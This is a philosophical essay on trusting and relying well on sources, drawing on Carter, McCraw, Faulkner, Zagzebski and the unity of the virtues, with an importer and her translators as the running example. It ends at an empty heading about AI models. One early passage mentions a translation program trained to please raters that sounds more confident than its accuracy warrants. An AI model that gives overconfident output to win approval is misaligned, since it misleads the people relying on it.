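Carter tests a person's competence at trusting only in conditions without manipulation. If someone poses as a doctor so well that even the most cautious patient would be fooled, a patient who trusts his advice hasn't shown that she trusts badly. Carter says she was not in proper shape, like a driver whom someone has drugged. Manipulation by the trusted person after she has trusted him is different, since a competent truster will sometimes be betrayed. In *Therapeutic trust*, Carter (2022) adds a city of liars as an example of an improper situation.

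Excusing the patient is fair, but sources commonly try to appear reliable. Freelancers choose their most flattering references, and companies design software to inspire confidence. If all of this counts as manipulation, people are seldom in proper shape, and we can infer little from their competence to trust well about how they will do with most of the sources they meet. If only undetectable deception counts, the test has to include ordinary deception, and a competent truster needs some ability to detect it.

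Some cases are hard to classify as manipulation. A translation program trained to please raters who could not read the original might produce English that sounds more confident than its accuracy warrants, although nobody set out to deceive the importer. She is alert and thinking clearly, so it seems more natural to treat the misleading confidence as a feature of her situation, like black ice for a driver, than as a defect in her shape.

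Sosa and Carter hold that human interests determine which conditions are normal for a competence. This suggests that the standard for competent trust can change. While persuasive but inaccurate sources are rare, an importer can trust competently without being able to handle them. Once they are common, people will want to know who can still rely well on sources, and someone who judged translators perfectly well by their fluency in 1990 may no longer be competent, even if nothing about her has changed. Similarly, in a country where the roads ice over every winter, a competent driver has to be able to handle ice.

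The exclusion also gives less protection at the second level. An importer can be blameless for missing a perfect forgery, but a fully apt truster is supposed to judge whether conditions are suitable. If she knows that forged certificates are circulating in her trade, she has reason to doubt her usual way of choosing translators, even if the certificate in front of her is flawless.

### Which risks can a skilled person ignore?

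No one can consider every possibility before relying on something. In *De Minimis Normativism*, Carter imagines the basketball player Stephen Curry practising free throws at midnight while, outside the arena, a beaver gnaws through a utility pole. A bite on the left would bring down the pole and put out the lights, but the beaver bites on the right, and Curry, who knows nothing about it, scores. Sosa's view implies that the shot is fully apt. But it would not have been fully apt if, without realising it, Curry had been almost too tired to shoot reliably.

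Sosa explains the difference by saying that performers may take "background conditions" for granted, meaning the conditions that must hold for them to be in proper shape and properly situated. Carter objects that a good performer should monitor some of these conditions. Chess players, for example, need normal glucose levels to stay alert, and professionals monitor theirs during long games. Another possible explanation is that performers need to attend only to what matters for their kind of performance, whereas anything could matter to an inquirer.

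Carter's own answer appeals to the rules that keep a practice going because they are worth following. Basketball players watch for signs of fatigue because doing so helps them play well. They don't carry gas detectors in case an anaesthetic is leaking through the court, although such a leak could tire them too. On his view, a skilled performer can ignore a risk if the failure it threatens wouldn't result from breaking the practice's basic rules, or if the practice's usual precautions wouldn't easily reduce it.

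For an importer, the usual precautions might include calling a translator's references and having a bilingual reader check occasional passages. Because these precautions would reduce the risk of a careless translator, she can't ignore that risk. The same is true of a colleague who has lost his bilingual reader's phone number. Carter's rule does not excuse him, because it is based on the usual precautions in the practice, not on what one person can do.

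The rule is less plausible for risks that nobody in the practice can reduce. In decision theory, a negligible risk is one so small that it should be ignored, but Carter's definition does not mention size. Suppose an order of ordinary value for her trade would earn the importer €2,000 if the translation is right and lose her €50,000 if it is wrong. She should turn it down if the chance of an error is above 2,000 ÷ 52,000, or about 3.8 per cent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the translator has a hidden fault which no established precaution would reveal, she should therefore refuse the order, but under Carter's definition she can ignore that risk and still trust fully aptly.

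Carter could answer that he is explaining when success deserves full credit, not advising people on what to sign. Those are different questions, but an account of calibrated reliance has to address the second. The importer still has to consider an unavoidable risk when deciding whether to sign, even though it may not reflect on her skill.

### Checking, insuring and building trust

Watching a source closely can reduce the risk of relying on it, but may be incompatible with trusting it. Carter discusses an example from Jeremy Wanderer and Leo Townsend (2013), in which a parent hires a babysitter and spends the evening watching her through a hidden camera. If collecting evidence about the babysitter destroys the parent's trust in her, it may seem that people can't improve their trust by reflecting on it.

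Carter replies that the reflection in convictive trust is mainly about oneself. The parent can ask whether she is a good judge of babysitters, and whether she is too tired tonight to judge well, without filming the babysitter. This solves part of the puzzle. But she still has to think about the babysitter to assess her own competence, because it depends partly on what he would gain by betraying her. Mr X went wrong by not thinking about this kind of incentive. She does not have to keep watching the babysitter once she has decided, though.

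An importer who merely relies on her translator has no such worry. If she has a tenth of his passages checked, she may trust him less than she would a friend, but she still relies on him for the other nine-tenths. As she has more passages checked, she relies more on the reader who checks them and less on the translator.

Some precautions reduce the damage from a failure without making failure less likely. In *Therapeutic trust*, Carter describes a parent who lends a teenager the car for a weekend and buys extra insurance. Hiring a team to accompany the teenager, by contrast, would make failure less likely. Carter holds that the parent can insure the car and still trust the teenager. Arnon Keren argued that trusting involves declining to take precautions, and Carter allows that this may be right about taking someone's word, since looking for further evidence means no longer relying on the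 word alone. The importer can insure against breakage without seeking further evidence about what her translator has told her.

The parent may also have lent the car to make the teenager more trustworthy. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and it looks like deliberate overreliance, because the parent trusts the teenager more than his record supports. On Carter's account, therapeutic trust aims to build trust through successful trust. It fails if the teenager crashes the car, but also if he returns it safely and the relationship is no stronger. It therefore takes more skill than ordinary trust. Someone who entrusts a teenager with a small cactus for the weekend has set a task too easy to build trust, while a chief executive who gives a new employee an enormous responsibility has probably set one the employee will fail. The other person also has to be open to a closer relationship. If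 he bears a grudge, he may do the job perfectly, for the money, and trust the person who gave it to him no more than before.

An importer might do the same with a promising trainee by giving him real contracts slightly harder than those he has shown he can translate. This can be consistent with calibration if she counts his improvement among the things at stake and keeps the contracts small enough that she can absorb his mistakes. But her hopes for him are not evidence that he has translated today's clause correctly, and she should not price her tiles as if they were.

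Relying on a doubtful source because there is no better one differs from therapeutic trust. Carter describes someone new to a city who has to leave for the weekend and asks the teenager downstairs to look after the dog because every kennel is full. He denies that this is therapeutic trust in any interesting sense, since it succeeds if the dog is fed and walked, whatever happens to the relationship. An importer with only one available translator is in a similar position, since she wants only a correct contract from him.

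## Can relying well be a trait of good intellectual character?

An importer might be an excellent judge of translators and still not bother to judge them when a translated contract contains good news. On Carter's account, she could have the skill of trusting well, but she lacks a settled concern to get things right. Responsibilists look for intellectual virtue in such concerns. If relying well is one of their virtues, people who take someone's word should be able to deserve some credit for it, but it is not obvious that they can.

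### Morris and the passer-by

Lackey's visitor to Chicago, Morris, learned the way to the Sears Tower from the first adult he saw. She uses his case to argue against the view that a person who knows something deserves credit for being right about it. That view has the advantage of explaining why a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief, but he owes it to luck and so doesn't know the time.

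Jesper Kallestrup and Duncan Pritchard drew a dilemma from the case in "Robust Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Anti-Individualism" (2012). Robust virtue epistemology holds that knowledge is just true belief reached through intellectual virtue. Kallestrup and Pritchard think this commits it to the view that whatever turns a true belief into knowledge is inside the believer, whereas Morris depends mostly on what is in the passer-by's head. Their Morris is more careful than Lackey's and watches for signs that an informant is unreliable, but they argue that his success is still due mainly to the informant. The robust virtue epistemologist must therefore deny that he knows the way or give up the claim that knowledge is to the knower's credit. As McCraw (2014) explains in *Virtue Epistemology, Testimony, and Trust*, denying that Morris knows threatens most of what people know from others, and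 giving up the claim about credit leaves the theory unable to explain why luck excludes knowledge.

Wayne Riggs denies that Morris, as Lackey first described him, knows the way. In a passage that Lackey quotes, Riggs calls it "terrible epistemic practice" to pick a stranger at random and believe him without hesitation. This seems too harsh, given how little Morris has at stake. If the directions were wrong, he would take a short walk for nothing and soon notice that there was no tower. But if he had a job interview there in ten minutes, he should ask a second person.

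John Greco replies that Morris both knows the way and deserves credit. Greco compares him with a footballer who receives a brilliant pass and easily scores. The passer deserves more credit, but the scorer still deserves some. Lackey objects that if so small a contribution earns credit, people who are right by luck will earn it too. The man with the stopped clock also used an ability, since he read the dial correctly.

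Riggs (2008), in *Two problems of easy credit*, separates credit as praise from credit as attributability. Morris's true belief might be attributable to him as an achievement even if he deserves no praise for it. This distinction may help defend the credit theory of knowledge, but it doesn't show that relying well is a virtue, because a gullible person's mistakes are also attributable to him. The dispute about knowledge continues, and Ólafsson (2024), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, still sees a challenge in explaining testimonial knowledge while keeping its connection with credit.

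### McCraw's virtue of trust

Benjamin McCraw agrees with Kallestrup and Pritchard that Morris's trust does most of the work on his side, but concludes that the trust is what earns him credit. In his view, they treat trust as little more than believing what one hears. McCraw, in *A Virtue-Theoretic Approach to Religious Epistemology*, sets out four conditions for what he calls epistemic trust. Applied to the importer and a clause that her translator has put into English, they are:

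- Belief: she believes that the clause means what the English version says.
- Communication: she takes the translator to be communicating this.
- Dependence: she depends on him for the belief.
- Confidence: she sees him as an authority on the matter.

The second condition concerns what the hearer takes the speaker to be doing. It is needed because people can also learn from a private journal, whose writer never meant to tell anyone anything. The third comes from an example by Elizabeth Anscombe. If a friend tells you that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, you believe what she says, but you aren't trusting her, because you already knew.

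McCraw argues for the fourth condition with the example of a gambler who owes money to dangerous people and bets on a team that is unlikely to win. He depends on the team to win but has no confidence that it will, so he doesn't trust it. Confidence isn't enough for trust either. Someone who is sure that a friend will water his garden, but has installed an automatic sprinkler in case the friend forgets, isn't depending on the friend.

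McCraw argues that such trust can be a virtue, which he defines as a deep, enduring and acquired excellence of a person, with a characteristic motivation to bring about some end. Some people's trust is clearly part of who they are. It is less obvious that they acquired it, since Reid thought that people are born trusting. McCraw cites the psychologist Melissa Koenig, whose experiments indicate that even toddlers trust some speakers more than others and that older children do this better. He concludes that people's trust improves with experience. But skills also improve with experience, so the experiments do not show that trust is a character trait.

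McCraw's account of the aim of trust is more helpful. On his view, trust aims at knowledge, as all intellectual virtues do, and also at placing the right kind and amount of reliance on someone trustworthy, with a degree of confidence that suits the situation. It lies between credulity and suspiciousness. The right amount varies, so a person can properly trust her spouse more than a stranger, and a physics professor more than a physics student. McCraw denies that evidence alone determines whether trust is good, but he expects people to use other virtues to gather and weigh it. An importer is credulous if she believed a translator without calling his references when she could have and had reason to.

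The virtue of trust is close to calibrated reliance, but it leaves out some good cases. If the importer has little confidence in the only available translator, she might use him for a small order and insure the shipment. Like the gambler, she relies without confidence, so by McCraw's definition she doesn't trust him and cannot be exercising the virtue of trust. Yet she may be relying on him exactly as much as she should.

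McCraw also allows both reliance and confidence to vary with the circumstances. His example of the professor and the student concerns how much each is likely to know, which should affect both reliance and confidence. The size of an order should normally affect only the importer's reliance.

### Does Morris deserve credit?

Morris believes the passer-by, takes him to be giving directions, and depends on him for them. Morris probably also has some confidence in him, if only because he assumes that adults near the station know where a famous tower is. McCraw argues that people can deserve praise for such attitudes because they can place them well or badly. But a credulous Morris would have the same attitudes, and might hold them more firmly, so Morris deserves praise only if he has placed his well.

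Lackey's story doesn't settle whether Morris was discerning about whom he asked. The first adult he saw could have been someone pulling a suitcase and frowning at a map. If Morris would have asked this person anyway and believed the answer, he is credulous and was lucky in whom he met. If he would have waited for someone else, he has some discernment, although he didn't need it that day.

Kallestrup and Pritchard's more careful Morris has some discernment, and McCraw gives a good reason to praise him for it. But robust virtue epistemology also requires that Morris be right because of his virtue, and he is right mainly because the passer-by knew the city. McCraw answers that the speaker's role can be vital without making the hearer's unimportant. Kallestrup and Pritchard could accept this and still say that the hearer's role is smaller. McCraw's answer therefore works only if a share of the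 credit is enough for knowledge, and Lackey's objection to Greco then applies to McCraw too.

Relying well could be a virtue even if this objection succeeds. A person can have an admirable trait even when it contributes little to a particular true belief. She can show the trait by declining to believe someone, or by what she does long before anyone tells her anything. *Social virtue epistemology and epistemic exactingness* rejects the extreme views that make either the individual or her surroundings solely responsible for what she gets right and wrong, and notes that some of the most effective individual traits concern how people structure those surroundings. An importer who finds a good bilingual reader before she needs one deserves more credit for her later beliefs about her contracts than Morris does for finding the tower.

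### Trusting and trusting well

Richard Combes disputes McCraw's account of trust. He holds that trusting someone is just believing that her record of being right supports relying on her in future, with no further attitude or feeling. It seems to follow that Morris doesn't trust the passer-by at all, because he knows nothing about the passer-by's record. McCraw replies that Combes confuses trusting with trusting well, since people often trust others without evidence.

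Combes (2016), in *McCraw on the Nature of Epistemic Trust*, admits that he had not drawn the distinction clearly enough. But he maintains that a person who trusts must at least think she has evidence, even if she is wrong about this. He also says that people commonly trust too readily, by ignoring easily available counter-evidence or by assuming that an expert in one field is also an expert in an unrelated one. He hopes that McCraw will go on to explain how to evaluate trust.

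McCraw's four conditions can't distinguish good trust from bad, because both meet them. He answers in general terms that trust is good when it expresses intellectual virtue. Virtuous trust is neither excessive nor deficient, and what counts as excessive depends on the situation. This may all be true, but an importer could not use it to decide whether to sign a contract.

McCraw could reply that no virtue comes with a set of rules. Nobody can state in advance how much a generous person gives, and people learn generosity from examples and practice. But generous people can often see whether a gift helped, while the importer may never learn whether she trusted the right translator. She needs more guidance than they do, and the rule for deciding when to pay for a check provides some. She still needs judgement to estimate the probabilities and costs and to notice what she has left out, but the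 rule helps to explain what relying too much or too little means.

### An ethical virtue instead?

Faulkner (2014), in *A Virtue Theory of Testimony*, rejects the idea that accepting testimony well is an intellectual virtue of character. He is arguing against Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), not McCraw. (Elizabeth Fricker, who wrote against gullibility, is a different philosopher.) Miranda Fricker holds that a good hearer simply sees a speaker as trustworthy or untrustworthy, much as a kind person sees that someone needs help. Past experience shapes what the hearer sees, but the hearer doesn't infer it from a rule, and reflects only when a mistake is likely or would matter. For example, an experienced importer might accept most translations at a glance but think harder about one for a large order.

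Faulkner objects that prejudice can distort what a hearer sees without her noticing. In Fricker's own example, from *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Herbert Greenleaf dismisses Marge Sherwood's correct suspicions about his missing son as female intuition. Faulkner argues that once people know this happens, they can be confident in their immediate judgements only if they may presume that speakers are trustworthy and just watch for signs that something is wrong. He thinks they have no evidence-based right to presume this, because a speaker's basic interest is in being believed. Being believed is how he influences the hearer, and that may or may not require informing her. Faulkner concludes that Fricker's account would work only if people could take their own virtue for granted.

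This counts against relying on first impressions, but not against the virtue of a hearer who reflects when it matters. Faulkner himself allows that someone trying to be a good hearer will sometimes judge immediately and sometimes reflect first. A habit of doubting one's first impressions of people could well be a trait of good intellectual character. But a hearer cannot take her virtue for granted even when she reflects. An importer who is prejudiced against translators from one region may read their references more carefully and find more faults in them, which makes her surer of her prejudice.

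Faulkner proposes that trust and trustworthiness are ethical virtues. He illustrates this with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant-colonel secretly lends army money to a merchant, Trifonov, who always returns it with interest. When Trifonov hears that the colonel is about to lose his command, he keeps the last 4,500 roubles and denies ever receiving any money. If the colonel was counting on Trifonov's interest in future loans, he should not have made the last loan and can blame only himself. But if he trusted Trifonov as a friend, he expected Trifonov to repay him because the colonel needed the money back, and he can reasonably feel betrayed.

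In this second kind of trust, the hearer thinks well of the speaker and presumes, without needing evidence, that he will respond to her need. Faulkner argues that such trust can still give her a good reason to believe what the speaker says. Where people share norms of trust, a speaker may tell the truth because the hearer is depending on him, and then it is no accident that her trust leads her to a true belief.

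Such trust may be an ethical virtue, but it can conflict with calibrated reliance. Faulkner accepts that a person can trust someone with a poor record, or against her own better judgement. The colonel needed to notice that Trifonov had made all his repayments while he could still expect another loan. Similarly, an importer who is about to retire should consider why her translator has been careful before she places her last large order. If he wanted her future business, his record is weaker evidence about this contract than it was about the earlier ones.

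### Must a virtue succeed?

So far McCraw's definition of a virtue has required good motivation but not success. He took most of it from Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), but her definition, which he quotes, also requires "reliable success in bringing about" the end the person is motivated to pursue. On her view, an importer who cares about the truth but regularly believes dishonest translators lacks the virtue of trusting well. Zagzebski later offered a reason for requiring success in the moral case: moral practices are meant to make the world better, so we judge people partly by how well they contribute to this. But she also allowed that there may be no determinate answer to whether virtue requires success.

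James Montmarquet argued in *Epistemic Virtue and Doxastic Responsibility* (1993) that intellectual virtues need not reliably lead to truth. Ptolemy, Newton and Einstein seem roughly equal in intellectual virtue, though their theories differ greatly in how much truth they contain. Montmarquet also imagines that a demon has secretly arranged the world so that intellectual vices are the best way to reach the truth. Galileo's lazy and incurious brother, "Schmalileo", would then do better than Galileo, but we wouldn't conclude that he was the virtuous one. Montmarquet puts conscientiousness, the desire to reach truth and avoid error, at the centre of intellectual virtue. Because a fanatic can also have this desire, Montmarquet adds traits such as impartiality and intellectual courage, which a person who wanted the truth would want to have.

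Sarah Wright (2009) gives an example closer to the importer's trade. Grace often donates to relieve suffering, but the charity she chose is a well-hidden fraud, and so are the other charities around her. Her money never helps anyone, yet she seems generous. McCraw takes cases like these to show that bad luck alone can't deprive someone of a virtue. He accepts that a person could therefore always trust virtuously and always be wrong, though he considers this unlikely.

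The examples are persuasive about people in rigged surroundings, but they don't show that a trait could be a virtue if it never worked anywhere. Galileo's habits of mind work in the actual world, which may be why we still admire them when we imagine them in the demon's world. One could therefore require only that a virtue succeed in ordinary conditions. This is a reasonable compromise, but the importer would have trouble applying it to herself because she may not know whether bribery and forged references are ordinary in her trade.

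Suppose two importers are equally conscientious and choose translators in the same way, by checking certificates and phoning referees. The first works in a trade where the referees are honest, and 95 per cent of the translators she chooses are accurate. The second works in a trade where a criminal gang supplies the referees, and only 20 per cent of the translators she chooses are accurate. Neither has discovered any errors. On Zagzebski's definition, the first may have the virtue of relying well, but the second lacks it. Neither can tell from her own experience which position she is in.

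Either importer might still have some evidence about whether referees are honest. If she thinks it 90 per cent likely that the referees in her trade are honest, the chance that a translator chosen by her method is accurate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 87.5 per cent. She can use this figure to decide how much to risk on a contract without first settling whether she is virtuous. If she has no idea how common such gangs are, she can estimate neither her translators' accuracy nor the likelihood that her disposition is a virtue.

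On Montmarquet's view, both importers can be virtuous, even though the second is systematically deceived. This seems right about her character, since she has done what a careful person would do. But a trainee who wants to avoid bad contracts would be unwise to copy her methods just because she is virtuous. The importer also cannot be certain that her motives are right. She may believe that she weighed the references fairly when she mainly wanted the cheaper translator to be good enough.

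Specifying what the virtue aims at could narrow the disagreement. If it aims at reliance that fits the evidence and the stakes, the second importer may succeed every time despite the gang, so she could meet a success requirement without having accurate translators. McCraw's aim is more demanding because it includes relying on someone who is in fact trustworthy. But the less demanding aim has a drawback. People want their reliance to fit their evidence largely because evidence usually leads them to the truth, and hers does not.

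Good motives may also lead to success in time. If the second importer learns that one of her referees was an impostor, she will stop relying on referees she cannot identify, while a careless importer will carry on. Conscientious people who learn of their mistakes will therefore tend to become more reliable, so Zagzebski and Montmarquet will often count the same people as virtuous. They are more likely to disagree about someone who never learns of her mistakes, as may happen when she relies on a source she cannot check.

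## Does relying well require other virtues?

An importer may care about the truth and choose her translators carefully, yet sign a bad contract because she is afraid to tell one of them, an old friend, that she wants his work checked. Her lack of courage makes her rely less well. If every virtue depends on others in this way, nobody can have the virtue of relying well without several others. Philosophers call this idea the unity of the virtues, and they have mostly discussed it for moral virtues such as justice and generosity.

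### Practical wisdom and the moral virtues

Aristotle's argument for the unity of the virtues, in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, depends on practical wisdom, roughly the ability to deliberate well about how to act. He distinguishes virtue in the strict sense from natural virtue, which even children and animals can have. A naturally generous child may give her lunch to anyone who asks. Without judgement, this disposition can do harm, just as a strong body without sight may stumble badly. Virtue in the strict sense therefore requires practical wisdom.

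Practical wisdom also requires virtue. A swindler may be good at finding means to his ends, but Aristotle calls this cleverness rather than practical wisdom, which requires good ends too. He thinks only a good person can see which ends are good, because wickedness distorts people's view of what is worth pursuing. So anyone who has one strict virtue has practical wisdom, and anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues.

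Aristotle accepts that people can have one natural virtue without the others, and he can say that a brave miser's courage is only natural. The miser is therefore not an obvious counterexample to the claim that having one strict virtue requires having the others. But the more often Aristotle gives this reply, the fewer people he can count as having any strict virtue.

The argument also assumes that practical wisdom covers the whole of a person's life. Neera Badhwar denied this in "The Limited Unity of Virtue" (1996), giving the example of a woman who is practically wise as a judge but not as a parent. She held that having one virtue in a domain of life requires having the other virtues in that domain, but not in other domains.

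Socrates considers stronger kinds of unity in Plato's *Protagoras*. He asks Protagoras, a celebrated teacher of virtue, whether justice, temperance and the other virtues are several names for one thing or parts of one thing. Protagoras answers that they are parts that differ in what they do, like the parts of a face, rather than only in size, like pieces of gold. Socrates replies that a thing can have only one opposite, and that wisdom and temperance are both opposites of folly, so they must be the same. This argument is unconvincing because "folly" can mean either ignorance or a lack of self-control.

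Wilson (2021), in *Unity of the intellectual virtues*, explains that scholars disagree about which view Socrates held. Terry Penner thinks Socrates held that the virtues are identical, which would be true if each were the same knowledge of good and evil. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith think he saw them as different applications of that knowledge, much as surveying and coastal navigation are both applications of triangulation. Aristotle thought Socrates was wrong to say that the virtues are forms of practical wisdom, but right that they require it.

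### Knowing what is at stake

Susan Wolf (2007) gives a more recent defence in *Moral Psychology and the Unity of the Virtues*. She argues that virtue involves knowing what matters, and that this knowledge is holistic, meaning roughly that people cannot fully understand how much one thing matters without understanding how much other things do. She concludes that perfectly possessing one virtue requires the knowledge needed for all the others.

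Calibrated reliance involves knowledge of this kind, because how much to rely on a source depends on what is at stake. Suppose the importer sells tiles to a nursing home, relying on a translated certificate that describes them as slip-resistant when wet. The translation has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and a check that would settle the matter costs €40. If she counts only the €1,000 refund she would owe, the check is worth buying only when the chance of an error is above 4 per cent, so she will rely on the translation. If she also counts €100,000 for possible injuries to residents, the threshold falls to about 0.04 per cent, and she will pay for the check. An importer who doesn't care about the residents will therefore rely too much on the translation, however well she judges translators.

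This shows that relying well requires some concern for others when they bear the risk, but not complete justice or kindness. John McDowell argued for the stronger conclusion about moral virtues. *What Knowledge is Necessary for Virtue?* (Bailey 2010) sets out his argument as follows. A virtue must always lead to right conduct, and any situation may call for several virtues at once. Someone who is insensitive to justice will therefore sometimes misjudge what kindness requires, so she can't be fully kind without being just.

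Gary Watson replied that a kind person needs to be sensitive to justice only where it bears on kindness. Similarly, the importer has to recognise what she owes the residents when she relies on a certificate, but she could still be unfair when dividing an aunt's furniture with her family. Watson admitted that it would be odd for someone to grasp the demands of one virtue only where they affected another. His point still allows that people can rely well and have faults elsewhere.

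### The versions of unity for intellectual virtues

Wilson asks whether intellectual virtues, on the responsibilist conception, are also unified. He distinguishes standard unity, the view that having one virtue implies having the others, from strong unity, the view that all virtues are in some sense the same thing. Philosophers have restricted standard unity in several ways to avoid counterexamples. The table shows what each version would imply about an importer who has the virtue of relying well on translators.

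| Version | Claim | What follows about the importer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | One virtue implies all the others. | She is also humble, courageous and open-minded, and not only about translators. |
| Limited | One virtue in a domain of life implies the others in that domain. | She is humble and courageous in dealing with translators, but perhaps not with doctors. |
| Decency | One virtue implies the absence of vice in the fields of the others. | She is neither arrogant nor cowardly, but may fall short of humility and courage. |
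| Cardinal | One fundamental virtue implies all the fundamental virtues. | She has all the fundamental virtues, if relying well is one of them. |
| Cluster | One virtue implies the others in the same group. | She has any virtues in the same group as relying well, perhaps including humility. |
| Strong (identity) | All virtues are identical. | Her disposition to rely well is the same thing as her humility and her courage. |
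| Strong (substance) | All virtues are parts or applications of one thing. | Relying well is part of something that also includes humility and courage, and she may have only that part. |

Wilson's main counterexample to standard unity is a journalist who is eager to discover important information and exceptionally good at asking the right questions, but tends to overestimate her intellectual strengths. She seems inquisitive but not humble. If so, the identity version is false too, because a person cannot have one of two identical traits and lack the other. Her case also counts against the limited version if she is arrogant about the subjects she investigates.

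Arrogance probably spoils some journalists' inquisitiveness, because they stop asking questions once they think they know the answer. But another arrogant journalist might interview everyone involved, listen carefully, and only then place too much confidence in her own conclusion.

The decency version fails if overestimating oneself is a vice, but not if it is merely a shortcoming. Wilson notes that this version is uninteresting if only extreme failings count as vices, and more open to counterexamples if ordinary failings also count.

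### Humility, autonomy, courage and attentiveness

If this journalist were choosing a translator, she would ask excellent questions about his training and references but then trust her own judgment of him too much. Such arrogance is compatible with inquisitiveness but not with calibrated reliance, because how far she should rely on a translator depends partly on how good she is at judging translators.

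The importer can make a similar mistake about her ability to notice errors. Suppose 5 per cent of her translated passages contain an error, each uncaught error costs her €100, and a bilingual reader charges €4 to check a passage. If she believes she would notice half of the errors from the English alone, she will expect to lose €2.50 a passage and decide not to pay the reader. If in fact she would notice none, like the museum visitors who knew no Spanish, she loses €5 a passage on average to save €4. Humility here means an accurate view of her limits, not a low opinion of herself. If she could notice half of the errors but doubted it, she would waste money on checks.

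An importer who relies on a translator also needs intellectual autonomy, a readiness to think for herself where she should. Without it, she might let him decide whether the price is fair, or ask him whether his own work needs checking. Autonomy is compatible with deferring to experts, which Hardwig showed is often rational, but she should decide for herself whom to rely on and for what.

Fear can cause both overreliance and underreliance. The importer who is afraid of offending her friend relies on him too much. Another importer may have excellent evidence that her translator is accurate and still turn down a profitable order because she dreads explaining a loss to her business partner.

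Without attentiveness, she may rely on outdated evidence. The translator's work may have begun to arrive overnight, or the former client who recommended him may turn out to be his cousin. If she doesn't notice, her reliance may fit everything she has in mind and still go beyond what her evidence supports, because she could easily have noticed more.

These examples show that calibrated reliance depends on other good traits, but only to some extent and only in dealing with sources. An importer can rely well on translators even if she is too timid to speak at public meetings. This fits the limited version of unity better than the standard one. But even the limited version requires the other traits to depend on calibrated reliance in turn, and they don't seem to. A person can be humble about her own judgement and attentive to what her translator does, yet have no idea how serious a mistake would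 be. Her humility may even make her credulous, which is one of the two faults between which McCraw places the virtue of trust. An Aristotelian could reply that her humility is then only a natural virtue, which again protects the thesis by raising the standard for having any virtue.

### A separate virtue, a cluster or practical wisdom?

Bailey's account of moral virtues suggests a looser connection. She describes some virtues as "close" because they require similar attention and practice. Kindness, generosity and compassion are close, since each involves understanding how others experience their situations. Courage and temperance are further apart. Someone who has practised one virtue has probably developed those close to it, though perhaps not fully.

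On this account, calibrated reliance is close to humility and attentiveness. An importer who regularly asks how good her evidence about a translator is gets practice at noticing what she has missed and what she cannot judge. Calibrated reliance is further from courage, because she can work out how far to rely on her friend and still be just as afraid to tell him. It can be a separate virtue and still belong to a cluster, as long as having one virtue in the cluster makes the others likely but doesn't guarantee them.

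Wilson proposes a closer connection, arguing that all intellectual virtues are parts of the love of wisdom, a disposition to want, and generally to get, important truths and understanding. Inquisitiveness is the love of wisdom expressed in asking questions, and intellectual courage is the same love expressed in responding to challenges. A person can have one part without the others, so the arrogant journalist is not a counterexample. Wilson maintains that the virtues still form a real unity, like that of gold, because each is nothing more than the love of wisdom in a restricted form. He also concludes that someone who has cultivated any part of the love of wisdom should find the rest easier to develop.

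Calibrated reliance could be the part of a broader intellectual virtue that concerns taking information from others. This would explain what is wrong with an importer who checks her sources only when doing so benefits her. Suppose she suspects that the slip-resistance certificate is forged but would rather not find out, so that she can honestly tell the nursing home she knew of no problem. Wilson denies that a scientist who asks questions only to become famous is intellectually virtuous, and he could criticise her for a similar reason.

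The love of wisdom does less to explain why the importer should pay a lawyer €600 to reread a contract for a €500,000 order but not one for a €2,000 order. She would learn the same kind of thing in both cases. Wilson could say that a lover of wisdom wants *important* truths, but the larger contract is more important here because more money is at risk.

Practical wisdom explains this better, because it involves weighing the considerations relevant to a particular decision. Wilson himself observes that even inquisitiveness seems to require something like it, since an inquisitive person has to ask the right questions of the right people on the right occasions. One could therefore regard calibrated reliance as practical wisdom applied to sources.

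Bad people can be very good at deciding how far to rely on others. A swindler may know exactly which forger to use for a passport and which for a bank statement, and never stake more on either than his evidence supports. Aristotle would call him clever but deny that he has practical wisdom. His reliance is calibrated if "the stakes" means whatever he cares about, but not if it includes what he ought to care about, because he has left out his victims. The nursing home example supports the second reading, since an importer who ignores the residents seems not only unkind but also too reliant on the translation.

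Calibrated reliance requires practical wisdom to determine what is at stake. It also requires some skill in assessing sources, which a person can lack while being wise about much else. A kind and sensible grandmother may know what her savings mean to her family and still be unable to recognise a fraudulent investment adviser.

### From honesty in one matter to honesty in another

The unity of the virtues also affects what the importer can infer about her sources. Suppose she accidentally overpays her freelancer by €300 and he returns the money. She wonders whether he would also refuse a bribe to mistranslate a clause.

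If standard unity is true and the translator has the virtue of honesty, he also has justice and the courage to resist pressure from the manufacturer. But returning the money doesn't show that he has the virtue, since he may only have wanted to keep a client. The thesis also makes virtue harder to attribute, because a single missing virtue would show that a person has none. Even if he is perfectly honest, he may still misunderstand marine insurance.

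Badhwar argues in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue* that someone can be just in the courtroom but not in the classroom. She finds support in Aristotle's remark that some people who are cowards in war face the loss of money with confidence. If she is right, the importer can infer honesty about bribes from honesty about overpayments only if the two also belong to the same domain.

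It isn't clear whether relying well requires other virtues. Badhwar defines a domain as an area of practical concern that a person can psychologically isolate from others and that is important enough to justify ascribing virtue. She allows that physical and social risks could be separate domains. Wilson asks whether the risks posed by heights and by snakes would then be separate too. The importer could reasonably treat the freelancer's dealings with clients as one domain, but the freelancer might see keeping an overpayment as theft and softening a clause as a favour.

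Rosalind Hursthouse, who defends a weaker form of unity, observed that people are surprised when someone known for generosity or courage behaves repugnantly. Daniel Jacobson was surprised that she found such behavior surprising, and *What's up with the unity of the virtues? (2021)* similarly objects that hypocrisy is common. Bailey suggests that even these opponents would be more surprised to see a kind person behave ungenerously than to see an honest person do so. She regards honesty and justice as fairly close, but finds it easy to imagine a very just person who tells small lies.

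The importer can do without any of these theses if she knows how often the two kinds of honesty go together. Suppose 80 per cent of freelancers would refuse a bribe. Of those, 95 per cent would return an overpayment, as would 60 per cent of the others. When hers returns the money, the chance that he would refuse a bribe is

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.864

or about 86 per cent. If he had kept it, the chance would have fallen to 33 per cent. His good conduct tells her little because most freelancers who would take a bribe would also have returned the money, whereas few honest ones would have kept it. These figures are invented, and real ones would also depend on how far people's conduct varies with their situation.

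### When bad conduct spreads in AI models

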